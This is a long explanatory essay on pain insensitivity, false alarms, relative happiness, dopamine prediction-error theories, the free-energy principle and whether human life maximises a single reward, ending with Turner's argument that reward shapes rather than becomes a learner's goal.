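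Six other children from three related families had never felt pain, though they could feel touch, warmth, pressure and tickling. All six had bitten their lips or tongue badly in their first four years, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had fractures or bone infections that nobody noticed until the child limped or stopped using a limb.

All six had two broken copies of *SCN9A*, a gene for part of a channel that lets sodium into nerve cells, including those that respond to injury. Other mutations make the channel overactive and cause extreme pain, as *Post-operative analgesic regime in a patient with congenital indifference to pain* (2025) describes. People can therefore inherit a tendency to feel less or more pain than usual, so selection could adjust the strength of pain.

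Knowledge can partly replace the missing signal. The older children in the Pakistani families knew what should hurt, and acted as if in pain after football tackles. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (2010) describes a British girl who stopped biting her fingers by age five because adults reasoned with her. But when she broke a bone in her foot, weeks passed before anyone took an X-ray.

Adults with the condition also injure themselves. *Mutant SCN9A Susceptible to Charcot Neuroarthropathy* (2021) describes a man who often burned his fingers with lit cigarettes and had badly damaged joints by his thirties. *Charcot spinal arthropathy* (2025) describes another man, who often jumped from great heights. He lost a leg below the knee and later had severe spinal damage, but he was still alive at 59.

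The effect on survival is less clear than the injuries. *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* (2018) states that the injuries shorten the lives of affected children, whereas Cox and colleagues found no reported increase in early deaths in the families they studied. Al-Hroub, Al-Salahat and colleagues (2024), in a case report also called *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, write that careful medical attention can lengthen life. The condition is too rare for reliable death rates. Fractures and infected wounds were presumably much more dangerous before there were surgeons and antibiotics, so the lack of pain was probably more harmful to our ancestors than modern cases suggest.

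### Why pain is hard to dismiss

Gwern argues that a painless warning wouldn't be enough for everyone, even if the British girl could learn by reasoning. The argument uses a model in which a slow outer process constrains a fast inner learner. A brain can plan badly for years before death corrects the mistake. Pain adds an immediate penalty to the brain's plans, and the brain can't remove this penalty just because a plan looks good.

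The essay discusses an imaginary mind, proposed by Ezequiel Morsella, for which running across hot sand towards water would feel good because it was the best thing to do. This mind's rewards come from its own plan, so if the plan were wrong and there was no water, the mind would also lack the signal that could expose the error.

Paul Brand's attempts to build an artificial sense of pain provide some evidence that knowing about a danger is not always enough to make people avoid it. His gloves and socks measured heat and pressure and warned patients who had lost feeling through leprosy or diabetes. The patients knew the danger well, but they ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When the device gave electric shocks instead, some of them switched it off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again. These patients got the device late in life, and a child who grew up with it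 might have learned to heed it.

The unpleasantness of pain seems to matter more than the sensation. Some patients who get morphine after a pain has begun report that the pain is as intense as before but they no longer mind it. Such a pain would be as easy to ignore as Brand's first warnings.

Painful pain is an outer loss, as Gwern calls it, only in a limited sense, because it doesn't measure deaths or descendants. It belongs to the inherited reward function, which selection has kept mostly beyond the learner's control. People can still act despite pain. They get vaccinated, and some have even sawn off a trapped hand to save their lives. One disadvantage of a signal that nobody can switch off is chronic pain, which continues long after it has stopped being useful.

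### Why most alarms can be false

Pain and fear also occur when nothing is wrong. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains why a well-designed defence would produce many false alarms. Let *C*ᵣ be the cost of responding, *C*ₔ the cost of not responding when the danger is real, and *p* the probability that it is real. If the response gives complete protection, it is worth making whenever

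$p > C_r / C_d$.

In Nesse's example, an animal uses 100 calories running away from a noise and loses 10,000 if a lion attacks, so it should run if the chance of a lion is above 1%. Suppose it hears 100 noises, each with a 2% chance of being a lion. Running every time uses 100 × 100 = 10,000 calories, while never running loses an average of 2 × 10,000 = 20,000. The animal does better to run every time, although about 98 of the 100 alarms are false.

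Nesse's claim that 99% of responses will be false alarms holds only for noises exactly at the threshold, where the chance of a lion is 1%. If half the noises that make the animal run have a 1% chance of being a lion and the other half have a 21% chance, 89% of the alarms are false. The threshold rises if the response is less effective. If running prevents only half of the attacks, it is worthwhile only when the chance of a lion is above 2%. Better hearing would reduce false alarms without making the animal less safe.

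The same reasoning applies to panic, coughing, vomiting and fever. Doctors can often suppress these responses safely because they are usually stronger than the situation requires. Occasionally, though, the response is necessary. For example, a patient who takes too much cough medicine after surgery can get pneumonia.

A panic attack in a supermarket therefore doesn't show whether the alarm system is faulty or well designed. Almost any amount of fear would be optimal for some assumed values of the harm from a false alarm and the harm from a missed danger, so testing the principle in a particular case requires independent estimates of both.

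### Why pleasure is relative and fades

Pleasure also depends on expectations. A pay rise is exciting for a while and then feels normal, and it is less exciting if all one's colleagues got the same rise. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007) explains both effects by treating happiness as a measuring instrument with a limited range.

Rayo and Becker set out the model in a 2005 draft of the article. A forager chooses where to look for fruit, and her harvest depends on her choice and on luck. She picks the option with the highest expected happiness. But happiness can't go below 0 or above 1, and she can't distinguish options whose expected happiness is too similar. Selection favours whichever rule for turning harvests into happiness leads to the biggest harvests.

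Suppose a woman gathering fruit can choose between two hillsides, one yielding 50 kg on average and the other 52 kg. Luck makes each harvest vary around its average, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 kg. If her happiness rose evenly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 100 kg, the hillsides would differ by only 0.02 in expected happiness. If she can't notice differences smaller than 0.05, she couldn't tell which hillside was better. Now suppose her happiness is 1 for a harvest of at least 52 kg and 0 otherwise. Her expected happiness is then 0.50 on the better hillside and about 0.34 on the worse one, a difference she can easily notice.

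Rayo and Becker prove that the best rule has this form. As her perception becomes more precise, the best threshold approaches the average harvest from the best option. (If extreme feelings carry a physical cost, the sharp step becomes a smooth S-shaped curve.)

The threshold has to move when conditions change. In a good year, when the hillsides yield 70 and 72 kg, nearly every harvest is above 52 kg and the forager can no longer tell the hillsides apart. If this year's conditions are the best guide to next year's, the best threshold is last year's harvest, so an improvement makes her happy only once.

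Other people's harvests are useful for a similar reason. If the weather affects everyone equally, comparing her harvest with the average removes the effect of the weather and leaves the effects of her own choice and luck. With both comparisons, her happiness depends on how much her harvest has grown relative to the growth in others' harvests, so a neighbour who has always been richer should bother her less than one who has just overtaken her.

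The model fits surveys that Rayo and Becker cite, in which income above basic needs affects happiness mainly through comparison with others. They built the model to explain such patterns, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful new prediction would be. The model also doesn't explain why some feelings hardly fade. Chronic pain can last for years, and the pain of a burn would be useless as a warning if people got used to it.

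If the model is even roughly right, feelings can guide learning and choice well without measuring fitness. A forager who gathers twice as much as her neighbours for forty years may raise more children. But in the model her threshold rises with her harvests, so her average happiness is the same as theirs.

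## Prediction errors in the brain

A forager whose happiness depends on last year's harvest is reacting to a prediction error, the gap between what she gets and what she expected. Neuroscientists use the term for two signals that need not occur together, one about how good things are and the other about what the senses detect. If someone expects apple juice but tastes orange juice, which she likes equally well, she makes an error in predicting sensation but not reward.

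### The temporal-difference error

The usual formula for reward prediction error comes from temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s. At each moment *t*, the learner has an estimate *V*(*t*) of the discounted reward still to come. Its error is

$\delta(t) = r(t) + \gamma V(t+1) - V(t)$.

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at that moment and γ is the discount factor. An accurate estimate would equal, on average, the present reward plus the discounted estimate for the next moment. The learner corrects its estimate by adding αδ(*t*) to *V*(*t*), where α is the learning rate. It doesn't have to wait for all the later rewards, because it uses the next estimate in their place.

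Suppose a light comes on, a short pause follows, and then a monkey gets a piece of fruit worth 1. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so we can take the value of the moment before it as zero. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and let the values of the light and the pause start at zero.

On the first trial, only the fruit is unexpected. The error is 1 − 0 = 1, which raises the value of the pause to 0.5. On the second trial, the pause has a higher value than the light before it, so the start of the pause produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, which raises the value of the light to 0.225. On the third trial, the light also produces a positive error when it comes on, of 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.20.

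| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the pause begins | Error when the fruit is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| After many trials | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, but no fruit comes | 0.81 | 0 | −1 |

Once the monkey has learned to expect the fruit after the light, the error occurs when the light comes on instead of when the fruit arrives. Getting the fruit then produces no error, and not getting it produces a negative one.

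### Recordings from monkeys

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, showed that dopamine neurons in the midbrain follow almost the same pattern. In recordings of single neurons in awake monkeys, 55% to 80% of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst when a monkey touched a small piece of apple or got a drop of juice, and the burst was much the same for both. A puff of air on the hand or a drop of salty water in the mouth did not trigger this burst.

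In one task, the monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then got juice. At first, most of the neurons fired just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell well below its normal rate when the juice would have come. No signal marked that moment, more than a second after the light, so the neurons must have had access to a forecast of the time as well as the reward. In a related experiment, the neurons fired again when juice came half a second early or late.

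A neuron that simply responded to pleasant things would behave differently, so this was good evidence for the formula. But recordings can't show that the bursts cause learning. Experiments on an effect called blocking provide better evidence of that. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a sound then accompanies the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound, because the food is no longer a surprise. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts how Steinberg and colleagues overcame blocking by stimulating rats' dopamine neurons, as one would expect if the stimulation replaced the missing error. Other researchers inhibited the neurons and got the effects of a negative error.

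To reproduce the timing of the bursts and dips, Schultz and colleagues had to assume that the brain represents each moment after the light separately, with its own adjustable value. They admitted that almost nothing was known about how the brain might do this. Much of the later dispute is about this assumption.

### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

In the original theory, all dopamine neurons use the same estimate, the average reward. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) proposed in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* that different neurons use different estimates, which together describe the whole range of likely rewards.

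The same reward can produce a positive error in one learner and a negative error in another if they weigh the two kinds of error differently. Suppose a lever gives either 10 drops of water or none, with equal chances. A learner that weighs both kinds equally settles on an estimate of 5. If a learner gives positive errors three times the weight, its estimate *V* settles where 3(10 − *V*) = *V*, at 7.5. One that gives negative errors three times the weight settles at 2.5. If 6 drops then arrive, the learner at 7.5 has a negative error and the learner at 2.5 has a positive one. If the lever had always given 5 drops, all three would have settled at 5, so the spread of their estimates reflects how much the reward varies.

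Dabney and colleagues looked for such differences in recordings from mice that randomly got one of seven volumes of liquid, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. When the mice got 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 dopamine neurons fired significantly more than their normal rate and 10 fired significantly less. In the mouse with the most recorded neurons, the same volume raised the firing of 6 of 16 neurons and lowered that of 5, so differences between mice can't be the whole explanation. Neurons that responded more steeply to good surprises also needed a larger drop before they fired above their normal rate, as the theory predicts. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* describes a similar diversity among neurons in the primate anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain.

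This is a refinement of the original theory. There are now many predictions and many errors, but they all concern amounts of one reward.

### Learning backwards from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, rejected the TD account altogether. They proposed that when an animal gets a reward, it looks back in memory for events that have come before such rewards more often than chance would explain.

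How often a reward follows a cue can differ from how often the cue came before the reward. Suppose a tone sounds 10 times and a drop of juice follows each time, but 40 more drops come without a tone. Looking forwards, 100% of tones are followed by juice, while looking backwards, only 20% of drops came after a tone. An animal that remembers the second proportion can work out the first with Bayes' rule, if it also knows how common tones and drops are. Jeong and colleagues argue that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. In simulations, their model reproduced many of the classic results that had supported the prediction-error account of dopamine.

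They then ran eleven tests in which they expected the theories to predict different results. They measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the region where the evidence for prediction errors was strongest, in mice. In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. On the TD account, the dopamine response should start high and fall slightly, because the first drops should be the most surprising. The response rose in every mouse, although the mice licked eagerly from the first drop.

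In another test, mice learned that sugar water came 3 seconds after a tone, and the experimenters then permanently lengthened the delay to 9 seconds. The mice adjusted their licking, but dopamine didn't dip at the 3-second mark, and the dopamine response to the tone hardly changed. The experimenters also didn't see the response move back from the reward to the tone during learning, although the middle column of the table suggests that it would. Jeong and colleagues noted that another recent study had a different result on this point.

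The tests are strong evidence against the standard version of TD learning, but weaker evidence against TD learning in general, because its predictions depend on how the animal divides time and events into separate situations. Jeong and colleagues concede that they can't rule out every way of doing this, and complain that this flexibility currently makes the theory impossible to refute.

### The dispute since 2025

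Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, added extra rewards to a task in which mice had learned that a cue predicts a reward. When the extra rewards came without warning, the dopamine response to the cue and the licking that followed it both decreased. When another cue announced the extra rewards, neither changed. On a simple backward-looking account, both kinds of extra reward should weaken the response, because both reduce the share of rewards that the original cue preceded.

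TD learning can explain the difference if the mouse also assigns a value to the time between cues. In the example with the light, if unannounced fruit raised the value of waiting from 0 to 0.3, the error at the light would fall from 0.81 to 0.51. If a cue came before the extra fruit, the cue would gain that value instead, and waiting would remain worth little. A commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), interpreted the result as reaffirming the TD account.

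*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* responds that mice may come to treat two cues that precede the same reward as alike. This shared association would survive, and protect the original cue, as long as some cue comes before every reward. The explanation is plausible, but separating it from the alternative would require an experiment that varies how similar the cues seem to the mouse.

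A result about the speed of learning is harder to explain with the TD account. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a short tone. One group waited 60 seconds between trials and the other waited 600. The first group needed 94 trials on average to learn and the second needed 8.8, so the total training time was about the same. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. The number of trials needed also fell in proportion to the time between them when mice learned to fear a tone that came before a shock.

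A backward-looking learner would behave this way if it updated its memory at each reward by an amount that grows with the time since the last reward. One could also let the learning rate α in the TD formula grow with that interval, but nothing in the formula explains why it should.

Other recent work favours prediction errors. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports on experiments in which researchers replaced water rewards with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres in mice, and describes the outcome as support for the standard model. Both sides use how much a mouse licks as a measure of what it has learned to expect, but *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* presents evidence that short dopamine bursts drive the licking itself. If so, licking isn't a clean measure of learning.

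Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the TD framework substantially or to abandon it. The basic findings from the monkeys are well established, but it is still uncertain whether the TD calculation explains them.

### What a prediction error corrects

Both theories assume that some events already count as rewards. In the TD formula, the reward *r* is an input, and Schultz and colleagues say that a brain needs access to a measure of reward before it can compute an error. Jeong and colleagues assume that some stimuli are meaningful from birth.

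Suppose one child loves olives (*r* = 1) and another hates them (*r* = −1). If a light comes before each olive, the first child's errors are those in the table, and the second child's are the same with the signs reversed. The errors correct both children's forecasts equally well, until neither child is surprised by an olive, but neither learns from them whether olives are worth eating. *Dopamine and learning* (Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes, 2025) supports this separation by describing experimental evidence that dopamine drives learning by producing a prediction error and not simply by changing how valuable the reward seems.

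An olive's value comes from elsewhere, such as inherited tastes and the body's current state. Dudhabhate and Costa cite a finding that the dopamine response to a particular food falls as soon as that food loses its value.

Keeping these errors small would also be a poor goal. A rat in an empty cage that expects nothing has no reward prediction errors at all. A rat that can choose between 1 certain drop of water and an even chance of 10 or none gets errors of about 5 in one direction or the other whenever it gambles, however long it practises. It also gets four more drops per choice on average. (Whether people maximise the sum of *r* over a lifetime is a separate question.)

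### Predicting sensation

A brain can learn from errors in predicting sensation without any reward. A baby who watches a ball roll behind a sofa can predict where it will come out, and a second later sees where it actually does. Because this happens with every sight and sound, a brain could learn a great deal this way.

Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed in 1999 that each higher area of the visual cortex sends the area below it a prediction of that area's activity, and the lower area sends back only the difference between the prediction and its actual activity. Their model network adjusts its activity and connections to reduce this difference. After training on photographs of natural scenes, some of its units responded strongly to a short line and weakly to a longer one, as many real neurons do, because the rest of a long line is easy to predict. Researchers have since found neurons in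 the visual cortex of mice that respond when a running mouse's view suddenly stops moving. Some other findings are more ambiguous. For example, neurons often respond less to a repeated picture, but this could be due to fatigue rather than successful prediction.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston extended the idea from perception to everything a brain does. According to his free-energy principle, perception, learning and action all lower a single quantity,

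$F = -\ln p(s) + D\big[q(x) \,\|\, p(x \mid s)\big]$.

The first term is the surprise of a sensation *s*, which is large when *s* is improbable under the brain's model. The second term measures how far the brain's belief *q* about the cause *x* differs from the belief Bayes' rule would give. This second term is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise.

Suppose a woman hears a rustle in her kitchen at night. Before the rustle, she thought there was a 90% chance that the cat was in there and a 10% chance that a burglar was. She thinks a cat would rustle with probability 0.2 and a burglar with probability 0.8. The probability of a rustle is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and its surprise is 1.35. If she still believes the chance of a burglar is 10%, her free energy is 1.47. Bayes' rule gives 31%, and when she changes her belief to match, her free energy falls to 1.35.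 She can't lower it further just by thinking about this rustle. She can lower surprise in future by learning how often the kitchen rustles, or by acting so that she senses what her model makes likely.

### The dark room

Hardly anyone wants to live in a dark, silent room. But if brains seek to avoid surprise, it seems that people should want to, since darkness and silence are very easy to predict.

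Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on the creature's model. People have evolved to expect to be fed, warm and free to move about. After a day in the dark room a person would be hungry, which would be very surprising under a model that predicts being fed. An animal that evolved to live in dark burrows would have different expectations and might be content to stay. In later versions of the theory, an agent also chooses actions that it expects to reduce its uncertainty, so a person in a dark room has a reason to look for the light switch.

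This answers the objection but greatly weakens the claim to a single objective, because any reward can be rewritten as an expectation. Suppose being fed has a reward of 2 and being hungry a reward of 0. If the model gives these states probabilities proportional to *e*² and *e*⁰, being fed has a probability of 88% and being hungry 12%. The surprises are 0.13 and 2.13, which differ by 2, as the rewards do. The inherited expectations therefore serve the same purpose as a reward function in reinforcement learning, and the principle doesn't determine what they are, so a salmon, a mole and a person could all minimise free energy and want entirely different things.

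"Expectation" also has to mean two things here. A woman in a famine predicts, correctly, that she will be hungry tomorrow. If that prediction were the expectation in the formula, hunger would no longer surprise her and she would stop looking for food. So her inherited expectation of being fed must stay fixed whatever the evidence, while her beliefs about rustling in the kitchen can change with it. A fixed expectation that makes her act until it comes true is hard to distinguish from a drive.

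The free energy principle still provides a common mathematical language for perception and action, which may be useful. Friston has compared it to the principle of least action in physics, which experiments can't refute, although they can refute particular models built on it.

### Many cost functions

In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016), Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording hypothesized that different brain regions learn by lowering different cost functions (another term for loss functions), so the brain has no single objective. They suggested that the genome partly specifies these functions and that the functions change as a child grows up.

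One of their examples is learning to recognise faces. Newborn babies tend to look at patterns with two dark spots above a third. A simple inherited detector for such patterns can't tell people apart, but it can detect when a face is in view, and another part of the brain can use those moments to learn what faces look like. Babies might similarly learn to recognise hands by noticing what makes other objects start to move, and then use hands to learn where people are looking. Each stage supplies a training signal for the next, and a crude detector may matter much less once the next stage has learned from it.

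Complicated goals are hard to specify in a genome, and the hypothesis fits with this because each inherited signal can be simple. It also helps with a problem that Schultz and colleagues raised. If one error signal covers every kind of reward, an animal can't tell which need an event has met, and may learn to approach food when it is thirsty.

Later research on dopamine supports the idea that training signals differ between regions. Dudhabhate and Costa describe dopamine neurons whose activity patterns depend on where in the brain they project, and many of these patterns look nothing like reward prediction errors. Some neurons track features of the animal's movements. Others respond when one reward replaces another of similar value, such as apple juice replaced by orange juice, so even dopamine signals more than errors about value. Several groups now explain this variety with multiple value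 functions operating in parallel.

However, different signals don't always mean different objectives. The optimistic and pessimistic neurons in Dabney and colleagues' mice signaled different prediction errors for the same liquid. A brain region can also learn by a local rule that doesn't minimize any function, so the claim that the brain has many cost functions is a hypothesis about its learning rules. Nobody has yet written down the full set of those rules for any animal.

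Birdsong is one of the clearest cases of a learning signal based on an internal standard. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song, then practises for weeks until his own song resembles it. In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in singing finches while playing a distorting sound over one syllable in some performances. The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable, and more when a syllable that was often distorted was left undistorted. The birds got no food or water for singing well. Their standard seems to be the song they memorised in their first few months. A finch that hears no adult during that time grows up to sing an abnormal song.

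## Is there one objective that a human life optimises?

As a young zebra finch practises, its song gets closer to the one it memorised, so it is fairly clear what the practice improves. A human life has no such model to compare it with. It is still easy to find a function that a life maximises, because any behaviour maximises some function, but most of these functions are useless.

### Wants that fit any behaviour

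Suppose a woman buys coffee every day on her way to work. The obvious explanation is that she likes coffee and knows where to get it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide such explanations into a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her mistakes. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Her mornings also fit these explanations:

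- She wants nothing, and her planner produces the same actions whatever she wants.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and she always picks the action with the higher reward.
- She hates coffee, and her planner acts on the opposite of her wants.

The claim that "everyone maximises some utility function" is empty, because we can always define a function that rewards a person for doing exactly what she does. If she buys coffee, the claim is true of her, and it would be just as true if she never bought it.

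Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. A program for the obvious explanation must be able to work out what the woman does in every situation. A few more lines turn it into a program for one of the silly explanations, and the one in which she hates coffee needs little more than two minus signs. The explanation we would accept probably needs a longer program than the silly ones, because it has to describe her mistakes in detail. People's mistakes can vary from one product to another. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine.

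Watching her in new situations wouldn't show which explanation is right either. The proof already assumes the observer knows what she would do in every situation, and all the explanations fit that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that when people judge what others want, they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone.

### Three tests

An objective should therefore do more than fit what a person has already done. A reasonable standard has three parts:

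- **Prediction:** knowing the objective helps to predict what the person will do in new conditions.
- **Route:** when the way to reach the objective changes, the person's behaviour changes to match.
- **Mechanism:** something in the person's body or brain responds to the objective and affects behaviour.

A liking for coffee passes all three tests. We can predict that the woman will look for a café on holiday. If her usual café closes, she will walk to another one, and her brain responds to the taste and the caffeine. The reward for doing exactly what she does fails the prediction test, because a list of what she does on mornings at home doesn't cover the holiday. The coffee-hater is harder to rule out, because she would behave identically. Evidence such as the woman's smile counts against that explanation, but using it requires an assumption about what smiles mean.

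The main candidates for the objective of a whole life do less well:

| Candidate | Prediction | Route | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive fitness | In conditions like the ancestral ones | Rarely | No |
| Things that contributed to ancestral fitness | Roughly | Yes, for each thing separately | Yes, for each thing separately |
| Prediction error | Not without a list of expectations | No | Yes |
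| Lifetime total reward | Partly | Mostly after trying the new route | Responds to rewards, not to their lifetime total |

### Fitness and prediction error

Inclusive fitness explains where human drives came from, but it fails the mechanism test because it is a criterion for scoring lives, not a signal that a brain receives. It also does badly on the route test. If a hospital sends a couple home with the wrong baby, raising the child does nothing for their inclusive fitness, yet they will love it as they would have loved their own. If they discovered the mistake six years later, it is hard to imagine them simply exchanging the children.

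One writer in an online discussion about AI proposed that human learning aims at whatever contributed to fitness in the ancestral environment, including cooperation, sex, staying alive and eating sugary or fatty food. This target allows for cases like the couple's devotion, because caring for the baby in one's arms usually did contribute to fitness. But the same writer calls the target "kind of indeterminate", and the tests show why. Hunger passes the route test, since people whose crops fail look for food elsewhere. Sexual desire passes it too, and each has its own mechanisms. The proposal is a list of objectives with no rule for trading hunger against sexual desire, or a better-paid job against living near friends. The brain may not have a fixed rule for combining these objectives either.

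Another participant objected that the proposal could be circular. If human values are by definition whatever people learn from their surroundings, observing that people learned them adds no information. The proposal avoids this problem only if someone can draw up the list from evidence about ancestral life before looking at what people want today.

Prediction error passes the mechanism test easily, because neurons respond to it, but it fails the route test. Watching the same film every evening would be an easy way to avoid surprises, but most people would rather watch a new one. Prediction error also fails the prediction test unless we add a list of inherited expectations, as the reply to the dark-room objection does. It is a much better candidate for what parts of the brain learn from than for what a whole life optimises.

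### What one number can express

Total reward does better, but it isn't obvious that a single number can express everything people want. According to the reward hypothesis, it can. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a ranking of histories (sequences of everything an agent observes and does) and of lotteries between histories. They show that a reward function and a discount factor can express the ranking if and only if it meets five conditions.

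| Condition | What it requires | Someone who violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | A student who can't compare a life in music with one in medicine, and isn't indifferent either |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | A man who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk, and milk to tea |
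| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third doesn't change their order | A woman who wants the highest pay within a limit on her average hours |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B | A father who would accept no risk to his child's life, however small, for an extra euro |
| Temporal γ-indifference | A first experience multiplies the difference between two possible futures by a factor that depends only on that experience | A cook who wants dinner to be different from lunch |

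Independence is the least obvious of these. Suppose the woman's limit is an average of 40 hours a week. One job pays 1,000 euros for 50 hours and another pays 400 euros for 40 hours, so she prefers the second. Now suppose each offer has an even chance of falling through, which would leave her with a job that pays 100 euros for 20 hours. The better-paid offer then averages 35 hours and 550 euros, and the other averages 30 hours and 250 euros. Both are within her limit, so she now prefers the better-paid one, and no single reward for each job could produce both choices.

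The last condition is new in the work of Bowling and colleagues. Together with the others, it makes the value *u* of a history that begins with experience *t* and continues with *h* equal to

$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$,

where *r*(*t*) is the reward for the first experience and γ(*t*), between 0 and 1, is a discount factor that can depend on it. If the cook has rice for lunch, his preference between fish and rice for dinner depends on γ(rice) times the difference in value between the two dinners. If he has fish for lunch, only the factor changes. He can't prefer fish after rice and rice after fish.

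In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already found tasks of this kind. They considered reward functions that depend only on the present situation and action. One task that no such function can express is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. Another has the same structure as the cook's two meals. Suppose both varied menus earn the highest possible total, *M*:

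$r(\text{lunch, rice}) + r(\text{dinner, fish}) = M$,

$r(\text{lunch, fish}) + r(\text{dinner, rice}) = M$.

The four rewards then add up to 2*M*. They also make up the combined total for two menus that repeat a meal, rice twice and fish twice. Neither menu's total can exceed *M*, so both must equal *M*, and the repeated menus are exactly as good as the varied ones.

These cases aren't rare. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small artificial environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, there were some tasks that no reward function could express. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. This matters for inherited rewards, because a genome has to supply one reward function before anyone knows where the child will grow up.

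Memory solves the problem of the two meals for a person, because the situation at dinner can then include what the cook had for lunch, and the reward can depend on it. Bowling and colleagues show that if reward may depend on a person's entire history, the first four conditions are enough, since the reward for each event can be the amount by which it improves her life so far. The reward hypothesis is then true of any goal that meets those conditions, but no longer helps to predict what a brain with limited memory will do.

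It is also doubtful that people's goals meet the first four conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the hypothesis excludes goals that can't be compared or measured on a common scale. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes a stronger claim by David Silver and colleagues, that maximising one reward is enough to account for intelligence. Silver and colleagues hold that a single number can represent a weighted combination of aims. This is true if the weights are fixed, but the woman with a limit on her hours has no fixed weight for an hour.

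Psychologists have shown that people often choose irrationally. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is different from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it also means that the theorem can't show that a human life maximises reward, because it is about which goals a reward could express, not which goals people have.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, suggest a way to resolve the dispute over whether a life has one objective or many. They argue that evolution produced flight, vision and hearing with only one criterion, survival to reproductive age. Organisms need only "satisfice", Herbert Simon's word for doing well enough. Hamidi and Deacon speculate that something similar happens in a living brain, where patterns of neural activity tied to different objectives compete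 and the successful ones spread.

This leaves out too much to be a good account of natural selection, since a bird that raises four young passes on more copies of its genes than a bird that raises two, even if both birds survive. It may describe some human choices better. Someone who takes the first flat that is cheap enough and near enough to work isn't maximising anything obvious. Hamidi and Deacon admit that the evolutionary mechanisms in the brain are hypothetical. They also contrast a single reward with theories that trace motivation to several bodily needs, but the two are compatible, because Keramati and Gutkin's drive formula combines such needs into one number.

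### Reward as a cause of wants

Even if a sum of rewards could express everything a person wants, she might not want the reward itself. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes a learner but does not generally become its goal.

Suppose a man passes a bakery on his way home, buys a roll and enjoys it. The taste produces a reward signal, which strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it, such as "the bakery is round the corner" and reaching for his wallet. None of these thoughts was about reward, so after many such evenings he goes to the bakery for bread. If he had instead been thinking "this will activate my reward system", the signal would have strengthened that thought, and he might have come to seek reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that some people do, but expects it to be a weaker motive for most.

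Turner rejects the objection that a process which strengthens whatever earns reward must eventually produce someone who wants reward. He argues that the same process favours everything that went along with reward. The man always got bread and reward together, so his evenings strengthened "get bread" exactly as much as "get reward". Once he cares about bread, or his dog, he has a reason to avoid anything that would make him care only about stimulation, because he would then neglect the dog.

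Another reply is that some learning methods have been proven to end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. But the proofs hold only if the learner explores very thoroughly, and a person who explored that thoroughly would have to try heroin and falling off cliffs.

Gwern disagrees with Turner and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms, as *when is reward ever the optimization target* recounts. Turner's argument was mainly about learners that don't plan with a model of the world, but people often do. A planner that could predict its own reward signals and ranked its options by them would aim for the most reward. Part of the disagreement is about whether the target belongs to the learning rule or to the person. A learning rule may steadily push a man's habits towards more reward (the tendency sense of "optimises") even if none of his plans aim at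 it (the planning sense).

### The experience machine and the button

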